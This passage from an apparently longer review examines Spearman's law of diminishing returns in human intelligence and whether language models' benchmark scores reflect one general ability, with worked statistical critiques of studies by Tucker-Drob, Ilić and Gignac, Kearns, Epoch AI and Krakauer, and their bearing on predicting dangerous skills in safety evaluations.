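The usual explanation is that every mental task depends on a few central processes. Detterman and Daniel argued that when these processes work badly, they keep all of a person's skills at a similar low level. When they work well, other factors set the limits, and those differ from skill to skill. The psychologist Mike Anderson proposed a more specific version, in which a single basic mechanism limits how complex the mind's specialised procedures can be, but constrains them less the faster it runs.

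Ian Deary and colleagues likened intelligence to income. Poor households spend nearly everything on food, housing, clothes and children, so their budgets look alike, whereas rich households can spend their surplus on almost anything. Able people may similarly have more room to specialise according to interest and motivation.

Tucker-Drob accepts that these accounts are plausible but points out that if a larger supply of general ability loosens the links between skills, the links should weaken through childhood as children's abilities rise. Instead, some loadings rose with age in childhood and fell in adulthood, and Blum and Holling also found that loadings increase with age. Tucker-Drob suggests that the demands on children may grow along with their abilities, leaving no surplus, but calls this purely speculative.

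If the law holds, it should affect how test scores predict real-world outcomes. According to *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?*, overall IQ should predict school achievement better among less able pupils, and narrower abilities should predict it better among more able ones. The evidence Tucker-Drob cites from adult life is mixed. Among adolescents in the top 1% of ability, the balance between mathematical and verbal scores strongly predicted whether they went on to scientific or literary achievements over the next 25 years. But a study of job performance concluded that its relationship with general ability is linear, with no sign of diminishing returns.

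### When one group varies less

The gap between low- and high-ability groups could also come from restriction of range, which weakens correlations within a group that varies less than the whole population.

Suppose a test correlates at 0.90 with general ability in the whole population, with both on standardised scales. As in the earlier example, general ability then contributes 0.81 of the variance in scores, and specific skill and measurement error contribute the other 0.19. Within the most able 2% of a normally distributed population, the standard deviation of general ability is only about a third as large.

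Variance goes with the square of the standard deviation, so general ability now contributes a ninth of 0.81, or 0.09. The other 0.19 is the same as before, and the total variance within the group is 0.28. General ability accounts for 0.09 / 0.28, or about 32% of it. The correlation is the square root of that share, about 0.57. In general, if r is the correlation in the population and k is the group's spread as a fraction of the population's:

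correlation in the group = kr / √(k²r² + 1 − r²)

The correlation between two tests falls even further. Two tests with equal loadings that correlate at 0.90 in the population would correlate at only 0.50 in this group.

The relation between the test and general ability has not changed in this example. An extra unit of general ability still adds the same amount to the score, and the residuals still have a standard deviation of 0.44 on the original scale. Someone who used the original regression line to predict scores for the top 2% would make errors of the usual size.

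Restriction of range might explain Spearman's original figures. With the same loadings and specific variance in both groups, the average correlation would be 0.78 among the 22 less able children and 0.47 among the other 78 if the less able group varied about twice as much in general ability. But restriction of range can't explain all the later evidence. Splitting a normal distribution at its median gives two halves with equal spread, and most of the studies that matched their groups' distributions still found a gap.

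### Tests that are too easy

Fogarty and Stankov challenged the law with a comparison from weightlifting. If the weights are moderate, a little extra strength helps a weak person a lot but hardly helps a strong person, who could lift them anyway. If the weights are very heavy, the extra strength may let the strong person succeed, while the weak person still fails. They argue that ordinary intelligence tests are like the moderate weights. The tests don't separate very able people well, so the correlations among those people are low.

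Their first study used harder tasks. They chose 25 boys with high scores on an aptitude test and 20 with low scores from 141 boys in one year group at an Australian school. The boys took four tests, such as finding hidden shapes and remembering sequences of tones, and also took the tests in pairs, attending to two at once. The combined scores on the two pairs correlated at 0.44 in the high-ability group and −0.02 in the low-ability group, the reverse of what Spearman's law predicts. Scores varied about as much in both groups, so restriction of range wasn't responsible. But the result is fragile because the groups were so small. The difference was significant in a one-sided test but not in a broader comparison of the two groups' correlations.

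In the second study, they measured speed on tasks that almost anyone can do, such as checking whether two numbers match. They compared 28 people of high general ability with 29 of low ability. The first component accounted for about 60% of the variance in the high-ability group and 58% in the low-ability group, so the effect had disappeared.

Hardly anyone in either study had an IQ below 80, the range where Detterman and Daniel found the steepest change, so the studies don't contradict the evidence about very low ability. But they raise the possibility that, among everyone else, the law mostly reflects how hard the tests are.

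### Skewed scores and bad days

A distribution is skewed if it has a longer tail on one side. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, used simulated data to show that skew can distort comparisons between low- and high-ability groups. Positive skew, with a longer tail of high scores, made Spearman's law appear to hold, while negative skew produced the reverse pattern. This happened even when the skew was small enough that researchers would usually ignore it, and real data from a study of twins reared apart broadly showed the same pattern. Most of the evidence for the law comes from such comparisons, which weakens the support that a large meta-analysis can give it.

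This criticism partly conflicts with the one about easy tests. An easy test bunches scores near the top and leaves a long tail of low ones, which is negative skew. Murray and colleagues' results imply that this skew should hide or reverse the law, but Fogarty and Stankov expect easy tests to create it. So poorly designed tests can distort the results, but not necessarily in favour of Spearman's law.

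Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated what happens when some people do badly on a whole set of tests because they are ill, unmotivated or confused by the language. These people tend to land in the low-scoring group, and because all their scores drop together, the tests look more closely related in that group. In the simulation, this was enough to produce the pattern the law predicts, and it could also satisfy some of the newer statistical criteria.

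### What better methods find

Tucker-Drob's study avoids several of these faults. Its scores came from a Rasch model, a form of item response theory designed to measure ability in equal units whether a test's questions are mostly easy or mostly hard. The scores did not pile up at either end of the scale, and the results were very similar when the analysis included only people within one SD of the average, where the tests had plenty of suitable questions. Tucker-Drob relied on curved loadings as evidence, and Murray and colleagues found that their skewed data did not produce these. But a Rasch model assumes that a test's easy and hard questions measure the same skill, and if they don't, the curve could still be an artefact.

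Other studies found less support for the law. *Modeling differentiation of cognitive abilities within the higher-order factor model* (2010) also tested directly for changes in the factor structure, and reported only weak evidence. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, dealt with skew by converting British twins' scores to a normal distribution before splitting the children into ability groups. At ages 7, 9 and 10, the first component explained more variance in the low-ability group, but the difference was mostly not significant, even with samples of over 800 to over 4,000 children.

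The strongest reply to the critics comes from analysing answers to individual questions instead of total scores. *Differentiation of cognitive abilities in the WAIS-IV* (Molenaar, Kő and colleagues, 2017) did this with the Hungarian version of a standard adult IQ test. Molenaar's slides about the work, *On the Problem of Spurious Non-Linear Effects in Aggregated Scores* (2018), report tests of both methods on simulated data that contained no effect. Analyses of badly scaled total scores still found one about 90% of the time, compared with no more than 6% for the question-level method.

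Among 1,112 real test-takers aged 16 to 90, the estimated effect was negative for all 14 subtests for which Molenaar reports estimates, and more than two standard errors from zero for 11 of them. It was close to zero for general information and similarities, and small for vocabulary. But among the adults Tucker-Drob studied, verbal knowledge had the most sharply curved relation to general ability. This disagreement fits poorly with the idea of a single central bottleneck, which should affect much the same skills in both countries. Molenaar cautions that the question-level method can't show whether the effect comes from general ability or from the narrower ability behind each subtest.

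The better-scaled studies make it likely that Spearman's law is more than an artefact, at least in adults. But the effect varies across skills, and even among very able people, scores on different tests tend to rise together.

### What carries over to AI models

The statistical warnings apply to AI models as much as to people, because they concern scores, whatever produced them. The leading models at any moment are a narrow group, like the top 2% in the restriction-of-range example, so their scores on different tests could correlate weakly even if general ability still predicted each skill as accurately as before. Benchmarks on which they all score near 100% would add the problem that Fogarty and Stankov describe. To find out whether the general factor is weakening, researchers need tests that are hard enough for the best models and scored on a scale where a given difference in ability produces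 the same difference in score at the ends as in the middle.

The form of the law also matters. In Tucker-Drob's model, the curve flattens but the residuals stay the same size. If a dangerous skill followed this pattern in AI models, an evaluator who extended a straight line from weaker models would overestimate the skill of the strongest ones, which is a fairly safe mistake. Residuals that grew with general ability would be much worse, because more models would then have a dangerous skill that nobody had predicted. Murray and colleagues produced growing residuals from skewed scores alone, so a finding of this kind would need especially careful checking.

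The explanations are much harder to apply to AI models. Psychologists sample people from a population that changes slowly, so norms from several thousand of them will usually suit the next person tested. AI models are few, and companies design them, so nobody can draw a representative sample of next year's models. Deary's comparison with income seems apt for a company that has to choose how to use spare computing power. But a company can also train a weak model intensively on one task, so a model doesn't need high general ability before it can specialise.

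Spearman's law compares people with one another, whereas the concern with AI is mostly what happens as models improve. Skills were less closely linked in more able people, but the links did not weaken as children grew more able. So even if the law were firmly established in people, it would be a poor basis for predicting how newer models will differ from older ones. Researchers such as Hernandez-Orallo, in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, have studied AI systems directly.

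## Do language models' benchmark scores reflect one general ability?

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Nearly every study of models' scores has found this pattern, known as the positive manifold, which Spearman also found in schoolchildren's grades. It is usually stronger in models than in people. Researchers' estimates of how many abilities explain it range from one to eight, mostly because their methods differ. A harder problem for safety evaluators is that scores would rise together even if the underlying skills were unrelated, as long as developers improved them all at the same time.

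### Early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The models dated from 2020 to 2023, and many were versions of GPT-3. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance in scores, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). They concluded that models have several distinct abilities.

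However, their method allowed the factors to correlate, and comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. If a single general factor explained all three correlations, each would equal the product of two loadings, so the loadings would be about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. Comprehension could then be almost the same as general ability. But three correlations are too few to test this, and the three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, as one might expect with 29 language models.

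The study also contained an early sign that post-training affects abilities unevenly. Instruction-tuned models (those trained on examples of how to respond to requests) tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50).

A year later, Ilić and Gignac reported a strong general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They used 591 models from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and 12 tests, nine of which they built from parts of MMLU. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human ability. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge, but a statistical model with all four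 didn't work. Their final version had only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading, alongside the general factor.

They suggested two reasons why the factor is so strong. Models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so their scores contain less measurement error than people's. The tests also covered a narrower range than a good human test battery and included no spatial tests. Low measurement error seems to be only part of the explanation, because the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, which are closer in length to human tests.

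### One factor or eight?

Later studies used more tests or more models, but their results differ even more. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores on ten widely used benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found a single factor, with all ten loadings above 0.76. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

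The two largest studies used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. Kearns analysed 19 sets of puzzles from one of its benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to individual questions from all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three correlated factors, 82% of variance together |
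| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | General factor with 66%, plus one narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 puzzle sets | One dominant factor, or three large ones, depending on how scores are scaled |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | General factor, plus one factor for each benchmark |

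The leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't cover the reasoning and agent skills that newer models were developing. The two largest samples therefore contain little evidence about the models that worry safety evaluators most.

### Counting and rotating factors

Maimon and colleagues extracted factors in the same way as Haznitrama and colleagues but used different rules to decide how many to keep. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors that random data of the same size would produce. Maimon and colleagues combined a rule that keeps any factor accounting for more variance than a single test with a target of 85% for the total variance explained by the kept factors.

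The single-test rule can be very lenient. If 60 models took 44 unrelated tests, chance alone would produce well over a dozen factors that passed it, and the largest would account for about as much variance as three tests. Some of the eight factors are weak. For example, no task has a positive loading above 0.38 on the one called social and ethical judgment. But all eight factors reappeared when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, and some merged or disappeared when the researchers allowed only six or seven factors. So the factors may well describe stable patterns in these 44 tasks, but they don't rule out a strong general ability.

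Researchers also have to choose a rotation. Once they have decided on the number of factors, many different sets of loadings fit the data equally well, and a rotation selects one that is easy to interpret. Suppose models take two programming tests and two writing tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.65, and tests of different kinds correlate at 0.33. Two uncorrelated factors can produce these correlations in either of the following ways:

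| | General factor | Contrast factor | Programming factor | Writing factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each programming test | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Each writing test | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

With two uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For a programming test and a writing test, the first description gives 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.33. The second gives 0.78 × 0.21 + 0.21 × 0.78, which is also 0.33. Two researchers could therefore make the same predictions from the same data while one reports a general factor with 49% of the variance and a small contrast between programming and writing, and the other reports two separate skills with about a third of the variance each.

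### Does the general factor just measure size?

Kearns argues that the general factor in such studies largely reflects model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 puzzle sets found one factor that explained 72% of the variance the tests share. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities" model, in which a language model's size influences each of its abilities. This model found three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

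But the new analysis also rescaled the scores, correcting for lucky guesses and counting a gain near 100% for more than the same gain in the middle of the scale. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no further difference.

Model size explains part of the correlation. When Kearns removed the estimated effect of size on each puzzle set, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models that did well on one set still had a substantial tendency to do well on the others. All three new factors also rise with size, so they are very unlikely to be independent of one another.

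For an evaluator, the number of factors matters less than how well they predict a language model's score on a test it hasn't taken. Kearns predicted scores on each puzzle set from scores on the other 18, using both the structured model and principal component analysis, which put at least 73% of the variance into one component. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error could easily have been due to chance.

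Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested prediction on a larger scale. They gave 65 models from 26 organisations the same questions from 163 tasks, then repeatedly set ten models aside. They could predict a set-aside model's scores on 112 other tasks from its answers to 16 questions, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Their method combined a general ability with several narrower ones, and its predictions were more accurate than those based on a single ability.

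This is good evidence for the first premise of the general-ability assumption, that general scores have correlated with other skills among models already tested. It is much weaker evidence about models trained in a new way. Krumdick and colleagues chose the ten models at random from the same group as the rest, so the same correlation was likely to hold for them. They also left explicit reasoning models out of the main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for those too. An average error of 7 points could also include a much larger error on a dangerous task.

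### Post-training can move skills in opposite directions

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the leaderboard data. A single factor fitted fairly well, but they preferred a structure in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark it comes from, because this structure predicted unseen answers better. They then estimated how each factor varied with a model's size and with the kinds of training listed on the leaderboard.

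The general factor rose by 1.05 units with a tenfold increase in the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Instruction tuning was associated with a drop of only 0.22 units in the general factor, but with larger changes in the factors specific to individual benchmarks. The specific factor rose by 1.82 for IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. It fell by 1.03 for MuSR, a test of informal reasoning in several steps, and by 0.66 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

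Further training as a chatbot, with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, was associated with changes in the opposite direction: −0.84 for IFEval, +0.52 for MuSR and +0.42 for GPQA. Many models had both labels. For these models, the estimates add up to a gain of 0.98 for IFEval and losses of 0.51 for MuSR and 0.24 for GPQA.

These figures come from models that different people trained and uploaded, so they can't prove that the training caused the differences. The estimates for MuSR and GPQA were also much less stable than the one for IFEval. Still, the figures fit the idea that developers can change particular skills while general ability stays roughly the same.

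The ranking of models by general factor correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% also ranked in the top 1% by general factor. Evaluators can trust such scores more for separating strong models from weak ones than for ordering the strongest.

### The choice of tests and models

A narrow set of tests tends to give a strong general factor. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the first component explains 95% of the variance, but all 23 tasks concern cybersecurity and only ten models took them. The result suggests that cyber skills correlate with one another, but it can't show that they correlate with general ability.

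Tests of an unusual skill can reveal a factor that studies using only reasoning tests would miss. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measures creativity in 83 models across six domains. One factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance in their scores, and for 76.8% after controlling for the models' ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

Some reports of a single factor are less informative than they look. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson gave 29 models 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. They attribute 99.8% of the shared variance to one factor, but they calculated this figure from loadings that already assumed a single factor. With 428 questions, the formula gives over 99% even if every loading is only 0.5. After they removed the general factor, questions from the same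 subject were no more closely related than questions from different subjects, which is better evidence for a single factor.

*JE-IRT* (2025) provides evidence against a single general ability. It places 112 models and individual questions in a shared mathematical space, and the differences between models are spread fairly evenly over many dimensions. But the analysis is of positions in that space, and a dimension on which models differ widely may have little effect on their total scores.

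The choice of models also matters. Many models on public leaderboards are slightly modified versions of the same few originals. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), for example, uses 145 models all derived from Qwen 2.5-7B. Related models get similar results. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.71 between models that users had merged or lightly retrained, and 0.78 between successive versions of a model.

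Near-duplicate models make a sample look much larger than it is. If a leaderboard had 500 variants of a weak model and 500 of a strong one, and the strong model were far better on every test, all the tests would correlate at nearly 1, even though the analysis had really compared only two models. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates in several ways, leaving samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591. All three gave very similar results, so duplicates probably didn't create the general factor they found. But the smallest sample relied on comparing models' names and sizes, which would miss related models with very different names.

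### Comparing old models with new ones

Later models do better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so a study that pools models from several years will show high correlations even between otherwise unrelated skills.

Suppose that mathematics and visual reasoning are completely unrelated among models released in the same year, and that each skill has a standard deviation of 1 within a year. Suppose also that the average for both rises by 1 every year. Over five years, the yearly averages are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which have a variance of 2. Each skill's total variance is then 2 + 1 = 3. The two skills share only the yearly rise, so their covariance is 2, and:

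correlation = 2 / 3 ≈ 0.67

With ten such skills, the first principal component would explain 70% of the variance. That is about as much as the general factors explain in the studies above, even though, among models from the same year, strength in one skill would not predict strength in any other.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) contains a possible example. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. But HumanEval, a programming test, has a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not among the five. This correlation is very uncertain because few models had scores on both tests.

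Pooling models from different dates can't fully explain the correlation between benchmark scores. The models that Ilić and Gignac studied had been on the leaderboard for a median of 147 days, and most had arrived within a few months of one another, but their scores still correlated at 0.73 on average. However, the models varied widely in size, which can also raise correlations.

Whether the pooled correlation is misleading depends on the comparison. It is a reasonable guide when an evaluator compares a new model with a much older or smaller one. To compare this year's leading models with one another, the evaluator needs correlations among models of about the same age and size. (Whether these have fallen over time is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

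### Epoch AI's benchmarks and the Claude component

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across a broader set of 17 benchmarks, although its description of the method gives the number as 15. A rank correlation compares the order in which two benchmarks place the models, so it isn't affected by scores bunching near the top. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

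The small gap suggests that categories matter much less than what all the benchmarks share. If every benchmark had the same loadings, the general factor would account for about 68% of the variation and the categories for another 11%. The remaining 21% would come from skills specific to each benchmark and measurement error.

Epoch AI warns that some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and that a wide range of release dates raises correlations. METR's benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024. In a shorter post about the same data, Epoch AI says that wide time ranges help explain some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models differ.

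Epoch AI has also applied principal component analysis to the data behind its capability index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance, less than in most of the studies above, perhaps because the benchmarks include games, video and computer use as well as written questions. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which may have made models look more alike than they are.

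A much smaller second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as office work or operating a computer, and relatively poor at video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had become unusually good at agent tasks without comparable gains in advanced mathematics.

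### "Deep" and "contingent" readings

The Claude component bears on Epoch AI's question of whether we live in a "deep" world, where one ability underlies every skill, or a "contingent" one, where developers train many separate skills at once. Correlations between benchmarks can't settle the question because they don't show what G, the general factor in the one-factor model, is. G is an ability inside the model in a deep world, but in a contingent world it could be the developer's overall effort, including its money, computing power and training data. A developer with more of these resources can improve its models at mathematics, programming and biology, even if each improvement takes separate work. The proof that two tests correlate at w₁ × w₂ doesn't depend on what G is, so both worlds can produce exactly the same correlations and general factor.

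Developers have good reason to train many skills together, because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI thinks they could keep doing so as long as they have enough data and computing power. The cost would be much higher in a "contingent" world, where skills improve together only because developers train each of them, and "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

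The history of AI has examples that resemble each world. AlphaGo became better than any human at Go but couldn't do anything else, while early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view. It says developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, but notes that reinforcement learning on such data might still improve other skills. Only transfer experiments can test that directly.

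Another approach, which Epoch AI proposes, would be to find a skill that no developer has trained models on and see whether scores on it correlate with general scores. Epoch AI cautions that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, and that benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract more attention, which would bias the choice of tests.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use with people. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which fits the idea of one general ability fairly well. But one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, the true correlation for the puzzles could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is at most a hint that an unusual skill can be independent of the rest.

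### A skill that nobody trained or tested

Deep and contingent worlds differ in what an evaluator can predict about a skill that nobody has trained or tested. Suppose a new model is 2 standard deviations above an older one in general ability, and the usual loading on that ability is 0.9. In a deep world, the evaluator could expect the new model to be about 1.8 standard deviations better at the untested skill. In a contingent world, the skill might not have improved at all. Without test results from any model, the evaluator couldn't estimate the skill's loading and would have no good reason to assume it was high.

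If nobody trained the skill, an evaluator who wrongly assumes the deep world, where benchmark scores reflect one general ability, will overestimate how good the model is at it. This might lead to unnecessary testing or a delayed release, but it wouldn't hide a danger.

The dangerous mistake is to rely on general scores to judge a skill that somebody has trained but nobody has tested. In the earlier example, a model was trained to exploit software flaws while its general scores stayed level. Those level scores would be reassuring only if the link between skills were deep rather than contingent.

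Real models probably fall somewhere between the two. Hardy and colleagues' results fit poorly with a purely deep world, since instruction following rose while other skills fell. But early language models improved at many tasks that nobody had trained them for, which would be hard to explain in a purely contingent world. Many dangerous skills overlap with ones that customers pay for, such as programming and biology, so they may improve even if no developer aims at them. To judge how much, an evaluator needs to know what the developer trained the model to do and how far that training carries over to the dangerous skill, and benchmark scores alone don't show either.

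## Is the general factor weakening as models improve?

The evidence so far doesn't show that the general factor is weakening. One 2026 study argues that language models' skills have become less correlated, but it includes only four models released since reasoning models appeared. A much larger dataset suggests that reasoning models' scores are, if anything, easier to predict than other models' scores. Neither establishes whether residuals (the gaps between a model's actual scores and those its general ability predicts) grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, which is what safety evaluators most need to know.

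### Game-playing programs and random agents

In 2019, Hernandez-Orallo tested whether AI systems follow Spearman's law of diminishing returns, under which scores on different tasks correlate less strongly among more able systems than among less able ones. The systems were game-playing programs and tiny simulated agents, not language models.

The 23 game-playing programs came from a 2015 competition in which entrants had to play unfamiliar video games. Each program attempted each of 245 tasks (49 games with five levels each) five times. A program that won at one task was only slightly more likely to win at another, with an average correlation of 0.106.

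Hernandez-Orallo ranked the 23 programs from weakest to strongest by average score and compared overlapping groups of five or more. Groups of 20, for example, contained programs 1 to 20, 2 to 21, 3 to 22 and 4 to 23. The average correlation showed no clear trend from weaker groups to stronger ones. It mostly rose and fell with the range of ability within each group, as expected from restriction of range.

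Able programs might win nearly all the easy games, which would hide the differences between them. Hernandez-Orallo therefore repeated the analysis with harder tasks for the stronger groups, judging difficulty by how often the programs failed. The correlations tended to rise slightly with ability, the opposite of what Spearman's law predicts. The rise was statistically significant for two of the six group sizes. But neighbouring groups share most of their members, so these tests probably make the trend look more certain than it is.

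The simulated agents were much simpler. They were 400 randomly generated programs of up to 20 instructions. Each agent occupied one cell in a ring of 21, and each cell contained a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule updated each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The agent could see the cells on either side of it, move, and change the value of a cell, and it earned a reward for having 1s nearby. Each of the 256 possible rules of this kind served as a task.

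In the first version, the average correlation was 0.125. Hernandez-Orallo suspected that this was because a program that wrote 1s everywhere would do well under many rules. In a second version, half of the tasks rewarded 0s instead, and agents could see whether their last reward had been high. The average correlation fell to 0.004. When stronger groups had harder tasks, the average correlation rose very slightly with ability.

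Spearman's law didn't appear in either setting, but both were weak tests of it because there was hardly a general factor to weaken. A single factor explained 22% of the variance in the video games, and 16% and 1% in the two versions of the simulation. Hernandez-Orallo acknowledges that at such low levels of ability there may be "nothing yet to saturate", and suggests that the general factor might even grow stronger with ability among AI systems.

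An early result from language models fits that suggestion. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024) reports stronger correlations between abilities in larger models. But its small, medium and large groups contained two, three and three models, far too few to estimate a correlation.

### A rise and fall in four periods

The main claim that the general factor has weakened comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. Krakauer divided 22 language models into four periods and applied principal component analysis separately to each period's scores on MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

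| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the share peaked while every company was taking the same approach of building larger models and using more data, then fell as companies began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if reinforcement learning were making skills less correlated.

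However, the last figure is almost meaningless with so few models. Once each test's average score is subtracted, three models can differ in at most two independent ways, and four models in at most three. All the variance therefore falls on two or three components, and the largest will have a big share even if the tests have nothing in common. For unrelated, normally distributed scores on four tests, the first component's share would average about 72% with three models and 60% with four, compared with the 79% and 64% that Krakauer found.

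The correlation of 0.43 in the last period is based on only four models, too few to tell whether the general factor collapsed or didn't change at all. With so few models, a true correlation of 0.73, the same as in the period before, could easily come out as 0.43.

Krakauer also mentions a sign of a second factor in the first and last periods, when the second component seemed to account for more variance than a single test. With four tests, that means more than 25%. The first period has only two components, and the second accounts for the 21% left over from the first, which is below the threshold. In the last period, the second component accounts for about 35%, but unrelated scores from four models would often pass the threshold too.

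### What the permutation checks cover

Krakauer compared the components with those from 10,000 shuffled datasets, in which each test's scores were randomly reassigned among the models to remove any real correlation. In the second period, the first component explained 92% of the variance, while only 5% of the shuffled datasets exceeded 61%. In the third period it explained 80%, against a cutoff of 64%. So a general factor almost certainly existed in both periods. The second component was never larger than chance would produce, and the last period had too few models to check.

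None of these checks compares one period with another, so they can't show that the general factor weakened. The best evidence for that is the fall from 92% to 80% between the second and third periods, when the average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73. But with groups of only eight and seven models, a single pair of tests would show a difference at least that large about 40% of the time by chance, even if the true correlation were the same in both groups. Averaging over six pairs of tests makes the estimate only somewhat steadier, because every pair uses the same 15 models.

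With the science benchmark GPQA Diamond as a fifth test, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that this decline must be real because models within a period are too close in age for general progress to raise their correlations. But the second period lasted 13 months and the third only about six, so general progress had roughly twice as long to raise the correlations in the second. Some of the decline may therefore come from how the models were divided into periods.

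In another analysis, Krakauer adds the models one at a time in order of release. The first component's share of the variance on the four tests peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. The change of direction at the peak is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but Krakauer cautions that consecutive values differ by only one model. The series also pools models from several years, which keeps the share high.

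### Tests near their ceiling

By the later periods, models were also approaching the highest achievable scores on several of these benchmarks. The average score on the five-test version rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third. Krakauer estimates that the best MMLU scores will level off at about 94%, and describes benchmarks near their ceiling as useless for factor analysis.

When models' scores bunch together near the top, the differences between them shrink towards the size of the measurement error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that a model's score can change by 1 to 3 points between identical runs and by more than 5 points between testing set-ups. Krakauer's scores come from many companies' own reports, so they contain both kinds of error.

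Suppose two tests measure exactly the same skill, and each score has an error with an SD of 2 points. If the models' true scores have an SD of 15 points, the two tests correlate at 0.98. If the models then improve until their true scores have an SD of only 2 points, the correlation drops to 0.50. The general factor would seem much weaker, even though the two tests still measure the same skill.

### Negative correlations that the method creates

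Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-test data and examined the remaining correlations. Seven of the ten were negative, and they averaged −0.24. Krakauer concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another.

But removing the first component would produce an average close to this from almost any data. The five tests had nearly equal weights in that component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average across the five tests. What is left must then add up to about zero for every model. If the five remainders have equal variance v, and each pair has covariance c on average, the variance of their sum is:

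5v + 20c = 0

So c = −v/4, an average correlation of −0.25. A model that scores above its own average on one test has to score below it on at least one other, whether or not its developer sacrificed performance on any of them.

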